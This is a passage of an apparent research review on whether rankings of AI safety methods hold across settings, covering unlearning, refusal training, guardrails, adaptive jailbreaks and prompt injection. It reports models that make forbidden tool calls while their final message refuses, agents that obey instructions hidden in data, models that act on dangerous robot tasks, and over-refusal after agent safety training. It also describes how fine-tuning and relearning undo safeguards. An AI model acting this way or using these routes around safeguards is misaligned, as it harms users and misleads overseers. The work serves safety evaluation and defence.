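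An early version of ECO relied on a similar pattern in WMDP. The testing software opened each prompt with a line naming the topic, and ECO's classifier learned to look for the word "college", which generally appeared in the names of the retain topics. Without the opening line, the classifier's accuracy fell to 37%, worse than guessing. Thaker and colleagues then trained their own classifier. When they trained it on WMDP's scientific articles, it sorted the benchmark's questions no better than chance. Training it on half of the questions instead brought the model's biology accuracy on the other half down to 31.7%, about the same as RMU's 31.2%. The articles and questions covered the same subject, so the change in format was enough to make the classifier fail.

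### From listed options to open answers

Users rarely give a model four options to choose from. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2027) applied twelve unlearning methods to a Llama model with 8 billion weights, then tested it on WMDP's questions with both multiple-choice and open answers. A second model judged whether each open answer implied the correct one. Switching to open answers changes both the request and the scoring, so there are difference nodes at Z and L.

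Their most useful comparison is between RMU and negative preference optimisation (NPO), a gentler form of gradient ascent. For an answer in the forget set, let r be its probability under the model being trained, divided by its probability under the original model. NPO minimises

(2/β) log(1 + r^β)

where β is a constant that the developer chooses. As r approaches zero, so does this loss, and training has less and less reason to push the answer's probability down further. Gradient ascent has no such limit and often ruins the model.

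On multiple-choice questions, the two methods looked almost equally effective at removing knowledge, with the model answering 28% correctly after NPO and 27% after RMU. On open-ended questions, 2% of replies after NPO and 16% after RMU implied the correct answer, compared with 70% before unlearning. NPO seems to have removed more knowledge, but it also damaged the model's ability to write. In one example, the model answered a question about viruses by repeating a meaningless string.

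The damage is clearer in a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B. After unlearning, it scored 76% with RMU and 72% with NPO on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, so a developer who used only that test would have seen little difference between the methods. But on GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic problems, it solved 90% with RMU and none with NPO.

The ranking on forgetting also reversed in this model between multiple-choice and open questions. Lower scores mean more forgetting, and the model answered 32% of multiple-choice questions correctly after RMU and 36% after NPO, but 34% of open questions after RMU and 28% after NPO. The lower score on open questions is a poor reason to choose NPO, since the replies after NPO were often unusable.

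Open questions can also miss knowledge that survives unlearning. In *K-Bench*, researchers taught a model the personal details of invented people, then applied gradient ascent to make it forget them. The model could then recall almost none of the details when asked openly, but it picked the right one of four options 59% of the time, compared with 11% for a model that had never seen these people. Testers need both open and multiple-choice questions, along with a check that the model can still write.

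### Changing access to the weights

No set of questions can reproduce the effect of an attacker downloading a model and training it further. In the diagram, this attack is a new kind of pressure, so the difference node points to A.

O'Brien and colleagues tested such an attack by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of biology papers related to the forget set. It took about 10,000 steps, or 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, and turned circuit breaking's slight lead over data filtering on multiple-choice questions into a large deficit. Circuit breaking failed quickly even when they fine-tuned on ordinary Wikipedia text, so a customer who adapted the model for an innocent purpose could restore the knowledge by accident.

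This is a true reversal, and a large one. It probably happens because circuit breaking leaves the knowledge in the weights and only disrupts how the model uses it, so training can repair the disruption. A filtered model never had the knowledge, so it has to learn it from the attacker's texts.

Circuit breaking did better on 1,000 questions whose answers were in the prompt. Another model wrote the questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and a non-expert could easily answer each one by reading the abstract. Circuit breaking still worked with the abstract in the prompt because it interferes with how the model processes the subject, wherever the information comes from. If Z includes whether the prompt contains the answer, the difference node points to Z, and again the original benchmark has no cases where it does.

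Models with both filtering and circuit breaking did well when the researchers either fine-tuned them or put the answer in the prompt. But when the researchers did both, no defence worked. This makes sense if fine-tuning removes the effect of circuit breaking and the prompt supplies what filtering took out. A developer who tested the changes separately could wrongly conclude that the combined defence was safe for a model with public weights.

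The failure may be less harmful than it seems. O'Brien and colleagues point out that an attacker who can find the right passage through a search tool could also read it without the model. The model would help an attacker more if it could combine many passages or explain them to someone who lacks the training to understand them, but these questions did not test either ability.

### Relearning, ordinary fine-tuning and compression

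The type of further training also matters. Fan and colleagues compared relearning, which is fine-tuning on part of the forget set, with fine-tuning on three unrelated tasks. Relearning ran for 100 steps of four texts each, and the unrelated training ran for 250 steps of 32 examples each. The table shows Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy on WMDP, where lower is better.

| Further training | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|
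| None | 36% | 32% |
| School arithmetic | 60% | 32% |
| Comparing the meaning of sentences | 70% | 35% |
| Judging the tone of film reviews | 53% | 36% |
| Relearning | 69% | 79% |

RMU is better after unrelated training and NPO is better after relearning, so the ranking depends on what someone does with the weights. These results are strong evidence for RMU if a company lets customers fine-tune a model on their own harmless data. The evidence for NPO is much weaker for a developer who expects deliberate attacks, because relearning restored most of the dangerous knowledge that the benchmark measures in both models.

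It is surprising that practice at comparing sentences could bring back knowledge of biological threats. One explanation is that NPO scored low partly because the model was generally unable to answer, which any reasonable training would repair.

These results seem to conflict with O'Brien and colleagues' finding that training on harmless text quickly undid circuit breaking, a close relative of RMU. But they tested a different method on a different model, trained on general text instead of narrow tasks, and ran up to 40 times as many steps. RMU's resistance to 250 steps of arithmetic is therefore weak evidence that it would withstand long training on general text.

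Compression changes the weights without training. Storing each weight in 4 bits leaves only 16 possible values within a block of weights, so rounding may erase some of the small changes that unlearning made. The difference node for compression points at W, the model's response. Fan and colleagues tested compression on WMDP and on MUSE, a benchmark for removing the contents of books and news articles. The scores below measure recall of facts on the books task.

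| | NPO, full precision | NPO, 4-bit | RMU, full precision | RMU, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books to forget (lower is better) | 2.1 | 30.3 | 24.4 | 8.2 |
| Material to retain (higher is better) | 55.3 | 48.8 | 59.6 | 25.8 |

On the forget score alone, NPO goes from much better than RMU before compression to much worse after it. But RMU improved on forgetting while losing more than half of its score on the material it should have kept, so compression probably damaged its memory in general. If we subtract the forget score from the retain score, NPO leads by 53.2 to 35.1 at full precision and by 18.5 to 17.7 after compression, and the second lead is too small to rely on.

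Storing the weights in 8 bits changed little on either benchmark. On WMDP, 4 bits also barely affected forgetting, with NPO staying at 28% and RMU moving from 27% to 26%. The result on books therefore shows that developers should test any 4-bit version they plan to release, but it doesn't show that compression generally restores what unlearning removed.

### Adding tools

An agent can reveal information that was never stored in its weights. *K-Bench* tests this with 5,000 invented people, each with a date of birth, an address, an occupation and an employer. The researchers stored these details in the model's weights, the prompt, a searchable collection of texts or a database, then asked an agent about people it was supposed to have forgotten. For each question, they counted a leak if the correct detail appeared anywhere in the agent's record, including its reasoning, tool calls and their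 results, final answer and a summary that the testers requested afterwards.

StaR, one of the methods tested, filters the model's written reasoning. The table shows the share of questions on which Llama-3.1-8B leaked information with StaR and, for comparison, with ECO.

| Where the secret is | No unlearning | StaR | ECO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 68.2% | 31.2% | 0.3% |
| Prompt | 22.3% | 11.2% | 0% |
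| Searchable texts | 60.2% | 60.2% | 0.5% |
| Database | 85.5% | 85.7% | 0% |

StaR more than halves leakage when the secret is in the weights but does not reduce it when the secret is in the database. The difference node is at W, as in other moves from chat to tools. In the database test, StaR cut leaks in the final answers from 83% to 46%, but the same details were still in the tool results. In another test, with realistically formatted records, leaks in the final answers fell from 99.4% to 1.4% while total leakage stayed at 99.4%, so testers who read only the answers would have thought StaR worked almost perfectly.

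Whether StaR has failed depends on who can read the tool results. If the results stay on the company's servers, StaR prevents many leaks to users. If customers can open a log of what the agent did, StaR doesn't hide the information from anyone who reads the log. The final answer is a surrogate outcome, and how well it tracks harm depends on the product's design. A company that wants to remove someone's information from its database would also do better to delete the record than to retrain or filter the model.

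Even when the secret is in the weights, measured leakage depends on which outputs are checked. Without any unlearning, the final answers leaked the secret on 15% of questions, but answers and requested summaries together leaked it on 68%. A developer who tests only the answers could easily miss the leaks in summaries, which a user can request from any agent.

### Changing the base model

A method may also work on one model and not on another, which again puts a difference node at W. *K-Bench* compares 20 published methods on three models, with the secret in the weights. Its score multiplies three terms:

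K-Score = (1 − leakage) × (1 − change in retained answers) × (1 − added failures)

Leakage here includes partial leaks, such as the right city in a wrong address. Added failures are the share of tasks that the agent no longer completes properly. Without this term, a method could score well by breaking the agent so that it produces no answer and therefore reveals no secret.

A different method led on each model.

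| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAT | 0.763 | Agent collapsed | Agent collapsed |
| RMU | Agent collapsed | 0.726 | 0.530 |
| LoKU | Agent collapsed | Agent collapsed | 0.743 |

The researchers recorded a collapse when the agent failed on at least half of either the forget questions or the retain questions. The Llama agent already failed on about half of the forget questions before any unlearning, so a method that made only a small difference could be unfairly labelled a collapse. But RMU raised the Llama agent's failure rate by about 40 percentage points and LoKU raised it by about 50, so their collapses were real. Each figure comes from one run with 200 forget questions and 200 retain questions, so small gaps between methods may be noise. FLAT beats RMU on Llama and loses to it on Mistral, and both gaps are far too large to be noise.

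A likely cause is that most of these methods fine-tune the model on plain questions and answers, which can make it forget the format the agent needs to call tools. If so, some methods might recover with more training on agent tasks. K-Bench tested the methods as published, without such training, so its results don't show the best that each could do.

The overall ranking of methods varied less from model to model than the top places did. In a separate comparison of six methods, with three runs each, the rankings on any two models had a correlation between 0.77 and 0.94. Results from one model can help a developer rule out bad methods for another model, but they are a poor guide to which method will be best.

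### Why ECO fails one test and passes another

ECO did badly on paired questions, yet in Llama it cut leakage to almost nothing wherever the secret was. The two teams tested different parts of the method. ECO has to recognise a question about a forgotten subject before it can corrupt the prompt. Thaker and colleagues tested ECO with its own classifier. *K-Bench* replaced the classifier with correct labels showing which questions were about forgotten people, so it tested only the corruption.

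ECO still works when the agent has tools because it corrupts the prompt before the agent calls any of them. It scrambles the person's name, so the agent sends the wrong name to the database and gets back no record for the right person. The secret then can't appear in the tool results, the reasoning or the answer. StaR acts later, when the secret may already have entered the transcript by another route.

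If the classifier catches a share d of the questions about forgotten people, and those it misses are otherwise typical, then:

leakage = d × (leakage when caught) + (1 − d) × (leakage when missed)

When the secret is in the weights, ECO's leakage is 0.3% for the questions it catches and would be about 68.2% for those it misses. Overall leakage would be 7.1% if ECO caught 90% of the questions, and 43% if it caught only 37%, the accuracy of ECO's early WMDP classifier without its opening line.

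The same formula helps to explain the verdict on another method, O3, which had a K-Score of 0.997 when the secret was in Llama's weights, compared with 0.906 for ECO. K-Bench still concludes that only ECO forgets selectively, and mentions O3 as an exception that requires perfect detection. But ECO had perfect detection too. For O3, K-Bench also measured leakage as detection got worse. When detection was no better than chance, leakage was 34.8%, close to the 34.1% that the formula predicts. K-Bench ran no such test for ECO, but there is little reason to expect ECO to handle missed questions better.

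ECO's advantage over O3 is that it works wherever the secret is stored. O3 switches off part of an adapter, a small set of extra weights, and in this test the researchers had put the secret in that adapter. O3 can't affect a secret in the prompt or a database, or knowledge from pretraining, which isn't in a separate part that a developer could switch off. O3's higher score doesn't show that it leaks less in a way that matters, because ECO lost points for partial matches, and models that had never seen the records also produced some of these by chance.

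Even with perfect detection, ECO has drawbacks. In the Llama database test, the agent failed on 73% of the forget questions, compared with 9% without ECO, and its K-Score was 0.345. On Mistral, it failed on 5%. When ECO let the agent answer from the database or the searchable texts, most of the answers gave another person's true details. These answers did not count as leaks because the tester had asked for a different detail. Counting those in which the other person was also someone the model should have forgotten would roughly double ECO's leakage score, to between 11% and 16%. In a real product, giving out a stranger's address could be worse than giving out the one requested.

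ECO would offer no protection if an attacker could download the model's weights. The secret remains in the weights, and the attacker could run the model without ECO.

### Which changes reversed a ranking

A change in the order of two methods counts as a true reversal only if it occurs on the same outcome and is larger than chance would explain. The reversal helps a developer only when the winning method is still good enough to deploy.

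| Change of setting | Node | Methods | What happened to the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| From single questions to pairs | Z | Preference optimisation and ECO against gradient ascent | The first two fell and the third did not, which is not enough to establish a reversal |
| From listed options to open answers | Z and L | RMU against NPO | Reversed on Qwen, but NPO's answers were often unusable |
| From questions to long fine-tuning | A | Circuit breaking against filtering | Reversed clearly |
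| From questions to an answer in the prompt | Z | Circuit breaking against filtering | Circuit breaking's small lead grew |
| From questions to relearning | A | RMU against NPO | Reversed, but both failed |
| From full precision to 4 bits, on books | W | NPO against RMU | Reversed on forgetting but not once retained knowledge counts |
| From weights to a database | W | StaR against ECO | ECO still leaked less, and StaR stopped working |
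| From one base model to another | W | FLAT against RMU | Reversed clearly |

Some methods also keep their advantage when the attack changes. Fan and colleagues tested several methods with features meant to make forgetting more durable. One trains the model so that small changes to its weights have little effect on what it has forgotten. Another, TAR, trains it against simulated tampering. These features generally helped against relearning, unrelated fine-tuning and jailbreaks, including attacks they were not designed to resist. The exception was the adversarially trained version of RMU, which showed no consistent improvement over plain RMU. TAR was more robust but gave much worse answers to open questions, so a developer would still have to check that the model was useful.

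O'Brien and colleagues likewise found that adding circuit breaking to filtered models helped against several attacks and did little harm elsewhere. The combination was better than filtering alone at resisting prompts with 16 worked examples and attacks that directly manipulated the model's activations. It failed when fine-tuning was combined with an answer in the prompt, but so did every other defence, so this does not change the ranking.

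Some differences between settings mattered little. *K-Bench* compared storing the secret in a separate adapter with merging it into the main weights. The choice explained only 0.1% of the variation in K-Scores, and the same method scored best in both cases. Rewording the questions changed leakage by at most 2.3 percentage points for any method on Mistral, where the agent was stable enough for a fair comparison. For these models and this kind of secret, a developer therefore has some evidence for leaving out the difference nodes for rewording and for how the secret is stored. The node for the base model has to stay, because the choice of model explained 9% of the variation alone and another 24% through its interaction with the method.

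## Refusal training: from chat to agents and from fixed to adaptive attacks

Refusal training, unlike unlearning, leaves a model's knowledge in place, so it works only if the model keeps refusing when a harmful request takes a new form. Researchers have tested whether models keep refusing by giving them tools, embedding them in other software, letting attackers try again and training the models further.

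### What refusal training teaches

In a typical training example, a user asks for something harmful in a chat, and the preferred reply is a written refusal. A model could fit such examples by learning to avoid helping with harmful aims, or by learning to begin with an apology when a chat message resembles the harmful ones from training. Both rules earn the same reward in training and the same score on a benchmark of chat requests.

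The two rules lead to different behaviour once the model has tools. A model calls a tool by writing the name of a function and its inputs, such as a patient's name. A model that avoids helping with harmful aims would not make a harmful call, but a model that has only learned when to apologise might. Chat benchmarks can't show which rule a model has learned, so developers also have to test what it does with tools.

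### From refusing in chat to refusing to act

In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) wrote each harmful request in three versions: a plain chat message, a message to a model with tools, and a message that put extra pressure on a model with tools. The tools could place trades, retrieve patient records or change grades. Twenty fixed rules checked the tool calls for forbidden actions, such as requesting protected data or leaving out a required approval. The table shows the results without the extra pressure.

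| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe tool call, all harmful requests | Unsafe tool call, requests refused in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 29% | 23% |
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 54% | 52% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 11% | 10% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 17% | 13% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 35% | 29% |

Llama and Qwen look equally safe in chat, but Qwen makes nearly twice as many unsafe tool calls as Llama. Mistral refuses least in chat but acts more safely than Qwen. A developer who chose between these models by their chat refusals could easily pick a less safe agent. The result does not show which method of refusal training carries over best, because the models also differ in size, data and other ways.

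Command R's low rate of unsafe tool calls may partly reflect how seldom it uses tools. It called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. It also called tools on only 40% of harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama. If a customer got Command R to use its tools more often, its unsafe calls might rise too.

The chat prompts did not mention tools, while the other prompts asked for specific ones, so the experiment can't separate the effect of having tools from the effect of the wording. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a stricter design that changes only the access to tools and keeps the prompts and policies the same. That design is better for finding the cause, but the first experiment may be more useful for predicting what happens in a product, because people do word their requests differently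 when they use an agent instead of a chatbot.

A model can also refuse and act in the same run. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six frontier models and found that they sometimes made a forbidden tool call and then declined the request in the final message. Even with explicit safety instructions, this happened 219 times in roughly 4,500 runs with harmful requests. A grader who read only the final message would have counted all of these runs as successful refusals. But the number of such runs is a poor measure of danger, because a model that never refuses would have none, so Cartagena and Teixeira mainly measure the share of runs without a forbidden call.

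Newer models have the same problem when they control robots. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on five dangerous tasks, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner. The models refused 73% of requests for written instructions, but only 19% of requests to do the tasks with a simulated robot arm, which they controlled using camera images.

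The models sometimes failed to recognise an object, but this can't explain the whole drop. When the researchers listed the objects and asked for a written plan, the models refused the burner task in 51 of 70 samples and refused to put a power bank in water in 68 of 70. When they had the same list but controlled the robot, they never refused either task. On the real robot, the models went ahead with the burner task in 174 runs and never mentioned pressure, explosion or flammability in any of them, although the same models raise these dangers in text.

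The simulation predicted the real robot's behaviour much better than the text requests did. When the six models tested on both controlled the position of the grippers, they refused 19% of the time in simulation and 18% of the time in 612 real trials. The gap was larger when three of the models controlled the joints directly (31% in simulation and 41% on the robot), partly because GPT-6 Astra refused half of its real toaster trials, saying it could not check that the toaster was unplugged and cool. The close match may not hold for other instructions, since there were only five tasks with one wording each, but it suggests that a fairly cheap simulation can reveal most of the change in refusals between chat and action.

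Gupta and colleagues looked for an explanation inside their models. Earlier work had found that refusal in chat depends on a single direction in a model's activations. In four of the five models, activity along this direction was weaker when the prompt involved tools, and in all five, weaker activity predicted unsafe calls. But restoring the activity to its level in chat prevented only 13% to 34% of unsafe calls in four of the models, mostly by making the model stop calling tools. In the fifth, Gemma, it prevented 90%, almost entirely in the same way. The weaker activity is therefore only part of the explanation.

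### Comparing remedies for agents

Training only on chats may also leave models with problems other than complying with harmful requests. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) cites work by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which reinforcement learning from human feedback failed to prevent misalignment when models moved from chat to agentic settings.

The easiest remedy is to add safety instructions to the prompt. In Gupta and colleagues' experiment, these instructions reduced the share of requests refused in chat that still led to unsafe calls from 37% to 11% in Llama and from 25% to 3% in Gemma, but only from 25% to 23% in Mistral. These comparisons are rough because the instructions can also change which requests a model refuses in chat. Cartagena and Teixeira found that changing the wording of the instructions shifted the share of runs without a forbidden call by 21 percentage points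 in the least sensitive model and 57 in the most sensitive. The benefit in one model therefore does not reliably predict the benefit in another.

*GuardianAgentBench* (2026) compared safety instructions with a guardrail, a separate safeguard that can intervene in the agent's actions. The instructions raised the benchmark score by only 0.3 for Gemini-3-Pro and 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.5, and lowered it by 0.3 for GPT-5.2 Pro. Weaker models gained more. The guardrail is the more dependable choice because it improved the scores of all six models, but it corrected only 30 of the 151 scenarios that an agent using Opus 4.5 had failed.

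Developers can also train a model to refuse harmful requests using agent tasks instead of chats. One such method, AgentAlign, appeared to reduce usefulness only slightly when it was first tested on harmless tasks from AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful agent requests. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) retested it on harder tasks that required several correct tool calls. The success rate of a small Qwen model fell from 64% to 17%, because the model had learned to refuse or avoid tool calls. AgentAlign does make the model safer, but a developer who compared methods on safety alone might choose a model that fails most of these harder tasks.

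A ranking of defences can carry over from one kind of agent task to another. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) set up several defences using the same 55 file-management tasks, then tested them without adjustment in eight other environments, including a database and a shopping site. Without a defence, 41% to 63% of attacks succeeded, depending on the model. One defence, ReDiR, had the lowest attack success rate in nearly every combination of model and environment. This is encouraging for a developer whose agent will get new tools, but it does not show that the best method in chat is also the best for agents.

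### Answer formats and scaffolds

Agents usually run inside a *scaffold*, software that passes prompts to the model, divides up tasks and combines the results. Gringras tested whether scaffolds change the safety scores of six leading models. The experiment produced 60,112 scored answers on four benchmarks covering social bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

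Two of the three scaffolds lowered the combined score by only 0.8 percentage points. One has the model alternate between reasoning and acting, and the other uses several agents. The third, map-reduce, lowered it by 7.3 points. Map-reduce splits a question into parts, gives each part to a separate copy of the model and combines their answers. It usually dropped the answer options when it split the question, so the copies answered an open question and a later step had to match their answers to an option.

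The loss of the options matters because the answer format alone can change a score. In a separate experiment, Gringras gave models the same questions with and without listed options. Removing the options raised the safety score on the sycophancy benchmark by 19.6 points and on the bias benchmark by 4.8, but lowered the general knowledge score by 9.2. One model went from 90% to 99% on the bias questions. A program read the chosen option when options were listed, and an AI judge scored the replies when they weren't, so the gaps combine changes in the models' answers with changes in the scoring. Gringras therefore attributes the gaps to how testers measure safety, not to a change in the models' underlying safety. A developer who adds map-reduce could remove the options without realising it.

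Models reacted very differently to map-reduce. On the same sycophancy questions, Claude Opus 4.6 lost 16.8 points and Llama 4 gained 18.8, an average gain of one point. Such cancelling helps to explain why the type of scaffold accounted for only 0.5% of the variation in outcomes, compared with 15.1% for the choice of benchmark. A developer should therefore test the chosen model in its own scaffold, even if the average effect across models is small.

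Gringras also examined whether the four benchmarks could be combined into one safety score for each model. A common way to judge such a score is the generalisability coefficient, G:

G = V_model / (V_model + V_other)

V_model is the variance from stable differences between models, and V_other is the variance from anything else that changes how the models compare, such as the choice of benchmarks. Gringras found a G of 0.251, so only about a quarter of the variance in the combined scores reflected stable differences. If someone assembled a second, equally suitable set of benchmarks, we would expect the models' scores on the two sets to correlate at only about 0.25.

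The 95% confidence interval for G runs from 0 to 0.879, so the combined score could be anything from worthless to quite reliable. The interval is this wide, despite the 60,112 answers, because the study had only six models and four benchmarks. Asking the same models more of the same questions would add little. This is a good reason not to base a release decision on the score, but it does not prove the score is bad.

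The study compares models rather than safety methods, and its only refusal benchmark uses harmless requests. It therefore can't show whether one kind of refusal training that outperforms another would still do so inside a scaffold. It does show that how testers detect refusals can change the conclusion. Gringras used an AI judge; searching replies for keywords instead would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings.

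Model rankings can also differ between benchmarks made for agents. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, ran twelve models on four such benchmarks and measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's W, which is 0 when there is no agreement and 1 when the rankings are identical. W was 0.10, no more than chance would produce. For example, Grok 4.20 was the most willing to carry out harmful requests but the least vulnerable to instructions hidden in its data, while Claude Opus 4.6 almost never carried out harmful requests but followed the hidden instructions every time.

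The four benchmarks cover different risks, so there is no strong reason to expect their rankings to agree, and their disagreement does not mean that safety rankings are generally arbitrary. One of the benchmarks also barely distinguished the models, because ten of the eleven in the calculation had a failure rate of zero on it. When Li and colleagues compared four work environments within the benchmark of hidden instructions, the rankings were similar, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.92. As with ReDiR, the rankings were more stable when the tools changed than when the risk did.

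### From fixed to adaptive attacks

In a 2025 re-evaluation of many defences, Nasr and colleagues found that methods that did well against fixed attacks often failed once attackers could adapt. Whether the methods' ranking also changes depends on how each one works.

Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, compared two forms of *consistency training*, which teaches a model to treat a disguised request like the plain version. Bias-augmented consistency training makes the model reproduce, after the disguised request, the reasoning and reply that it originally gave to the plain one. Activation consistency training instead makes the model's internal activations match just before it starts to respond. It minimises

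Σ_ℓ Σ_t ‖h(disguised)[ℓ, t] − h₀(plain)[ℓ, t]‖²

Here h₀ denotes the original model's activations and h the activations of the model being trained. The sum runs over every layer ℓ and the last few tokens t, which mark the end of the user's message and the start of the reply. These tokens are the same in both prompts, no matter how different the requests look.

The researchers trained five reasoning models with each method on the same pairs of requests. Both methods protected well against fixed jailbreaks. The researchers then tested attackers that could practise against each defended model. These attackers succeeded almost every time against undefended models, but almost never against three of the models with activation training. Bias-augmented training was much less reliable against them, although the two methods did about equally well on one model, GPT-OSS-20B.

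For a different threat, prompt injection, the ranking on GPT-OSS-20B reversed between fixed and adaptive attacks. In one set of fixed attacks, 4.4% succeeded against bias-augmented training and 29.6% against activation training. With adaptive attackers, the rates were 57.4% and 37.0%. The adaptive attacks used a different set of tasks, which may account for some of the change. But bias-augmented training did better across the fixed tests as a whole, so the reversal is probably not due only to the tasks. For a developer who expects determined attackers, activation training is the better choice for this model, though a 37% attack success rate would still be too high for many uses.

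Activation training was not better in every test. On Phi-4-reasoning, bias-augmented training was more robust to adaptive prompt injection, but it also made the model worse at ordinary tasks. On Gemma-4-E4B-it, neither method withstood adaptive prompt injection. Shah and colleagues also report that bias-augmented training was slightly better against jailbreaks in an earlier comparison on models that do not reason at length before replying. The difference may arise because bias-augmented training must imitate a reasoning model's entire long train of thought, while activation training acts before the reasoning begins.

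In another comparison, adaptive attacks succeeded much more often than fixed ones, but the ranking of the defences stayed mostly the same. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) tested defences that need no training. A self-reminder is an instruction to the model to decline harmful requests, and spotlighting is an instruction to treat the user's message as data. The layered defence uses both and then has the model review its own reply in a fresh context. The attackers could read the replies and learn whether each attempt had succeeded, but they were not told which defence they faced. They had ten attempts at each of 300 harmful goals. The table shows how often they succeeded, compared with a single fixed prompt for each goal.

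| Defence | Qwen2.5-7B, fixed | Qwen2.5-7B, ten attempts | Llama-3.1-8B, fixed | Llama-3.1-8B, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 21.7% | 47.7% |
| Self-reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 16.3% |
| Spotlighting | 20.3% | 56.7% | 7.0% | 31.3% |
| Layered | 9.7% | 45.0% | 4.0% | 11.7% |

On Qwen, the ranking of the defences stayed the same, but the success rate against the layered defence rose from 9.7% in the fixed test to 45.0% with ten attempts. Bayoumi and colleagues conclude that the fixed test overstated the protection about threefold. That depends on how protection is measured, since the number of successes the layered defence prevented per hundred goals grew from 24 in the fixed test to 29 with ten attempts. The fixed test was useful for choosing between the defences, but it was a very poor guide to whether any of them was good enough.

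Most of the increase on Qwen came from repeated attempts. In a sample of 100 goals, attackers who could not see the replies still defeated the layered defence on 41, compared with 48 for those who could. This suggests estimating the success rate over several attempts from the rate for one. If every attempt had an independent 9.7% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 64% of the time. The real rate was lower because some goals are much harder to achieve than others, so an attempt is less likely to succeed if earlier ones have failed. The calculation can therefore serve as a rough upper estimate, provided that attackers don't improve much from one attempt to the next.

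On Llama, the self-reminder and spotlighting differed by only one percentage point in the fixed test, but with ten attempts spotlighting failed almost twice as often. Bayoumi and colleagues say that the fixed test ranked the two in the wrong order. A one-point gap is well within chance, so it is more accurate to say that the test could not distinguish them, which still matters to a developer who has to choose one.

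The layered defence had the lowest attack success rate on both models, but it also raised false refusals on harmless prompts written to sound harmful, from 9.6% to 19.6% on Qwen and from 8.0% to 25.6% on Llama. On Llama with ten attempts, the layered defence's lead over the self-reminder was small enough to be due to chance. Whether the extra review is worth adding may therefore depend on how well the model recognises harm in its own replies.

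### Further fine-tuning

Customers often fine-tune a model for their own work, and this can weaken its refusals even if their data is harmless. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, fine-tuned four models on up to five subjects and averaged their refusal rates across seven benchmarks. Refusals fell in 15 of 16 cases. Training on mathematics lowered the average by at most 5.6 percentage points. Training on code lowered it by 0.3 to 64.5 points depending on the model, so knowing the subject is not enough to predict how much refusals will fall.

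The researchers also compared ways to repair the models. Task Arithmetic adds a correction directly to the weights, SafeGrad repeats the fine-tuning with a constraint that preserves refusals, and NPO, the unlearning method from the previous section, trains the model not to give harmful replies. The table shows average refusal rates.

| Model and fine-tuning subject | Before repair | Task Arithmetic | SafeGrad | NPO |
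|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 78% | 97% | 94% | 94% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, law | 52% | 73% | 94% | 83% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, code | 51% | 71% | 95% | 99% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, code | 14% | 68% | 89% | 99% |

A different method scores highest on each subject, but the evidence for a reversal is weaker than it looks. Each figure comes from a single run, and Task Arithmetic leads on mathematics by only three points. SafeGrad also starts again from the original model, while the other two methods repair the damaged one. A model that refused everything would score 100%, which is a particular concern for NPO because it left another model unable to solve school arithmetic problems when researchers used it to remove dangerous knowledge. Before choosing a method, a developer would need to see how each repaired model handles harmless requests.

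General refusal tests can also miss the harm that matters for a particular product. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 1,035 loan decisions, and its refusals on a general test of harmful requests fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%. But on prompts designed to elicit unfair lending, the share of replies that justified a decision by a protected characteristic, such as sex or religion, rose from 67% to 96%. This increase is better evidence of harm than the fall in refusals on the same prompts, from 8.3% to zero, because the percentages suggest a test of only about 24 prompts, with two refusals before fine-tuning and none after.

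After repair, the same model refused 97.5% of requests in the general test, more than before fine-tuning. But 83% of its replies to the lending prompts were still biased, compared with 67% originally. A developer relying on the general test would have concluded that the repaired model was safer than the original, when it was less safe for its intended job.

Safety training may last longer in agents than in chat models. Most work on chat has found that further training easily undoes refusals, but *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) found that safety gains in agents survived later training for helpfulness. The paper suggests that safety and helpfulness overlap more for agents. For instance, an agent that checks before deleting a file is both safer and more useful. This overlap would do less to protect refusals of plainly harmful requests, and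 other researchers have found that later training can weaken safety in agents too.

### Two safeguards that helped 13 other models

Some safeguards carry over to models their designers never tested. In *Beyond Benchmark Islands*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-8B's failures as an agent across 24 scenarios and designed two safeguards in response. The first labels everything a tool returns as untrusted data, so that the model does not follow instructions hidden in it. The second holds back risky actions, such as sending a message or changing a protected file, until someone confirms them. Together they cut failures from four to one without causing new refusals of legitimate tasks.

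The researchers then added the same safeguards, unchanged, to 13 other models and tested them on 100 scenarios. They rated each scenario's severity from 1 to 5 and divided the total severity of the failed scenarios by the total for all scenarios. This score fell for every model, by 0.019 to 0.481, and two models no longer failed any scenarios. An attempt at a forbidden action counted as a failure even if the safeguard blocked it, so blocking alone does not explain the improvement. The instructions that accompanied the safeguards may have caused much of it. By contrast, Cartagena and Teixeira found that blocking forbidden calls reduced leaks of personal information but did not make models attempt fewer such calls.

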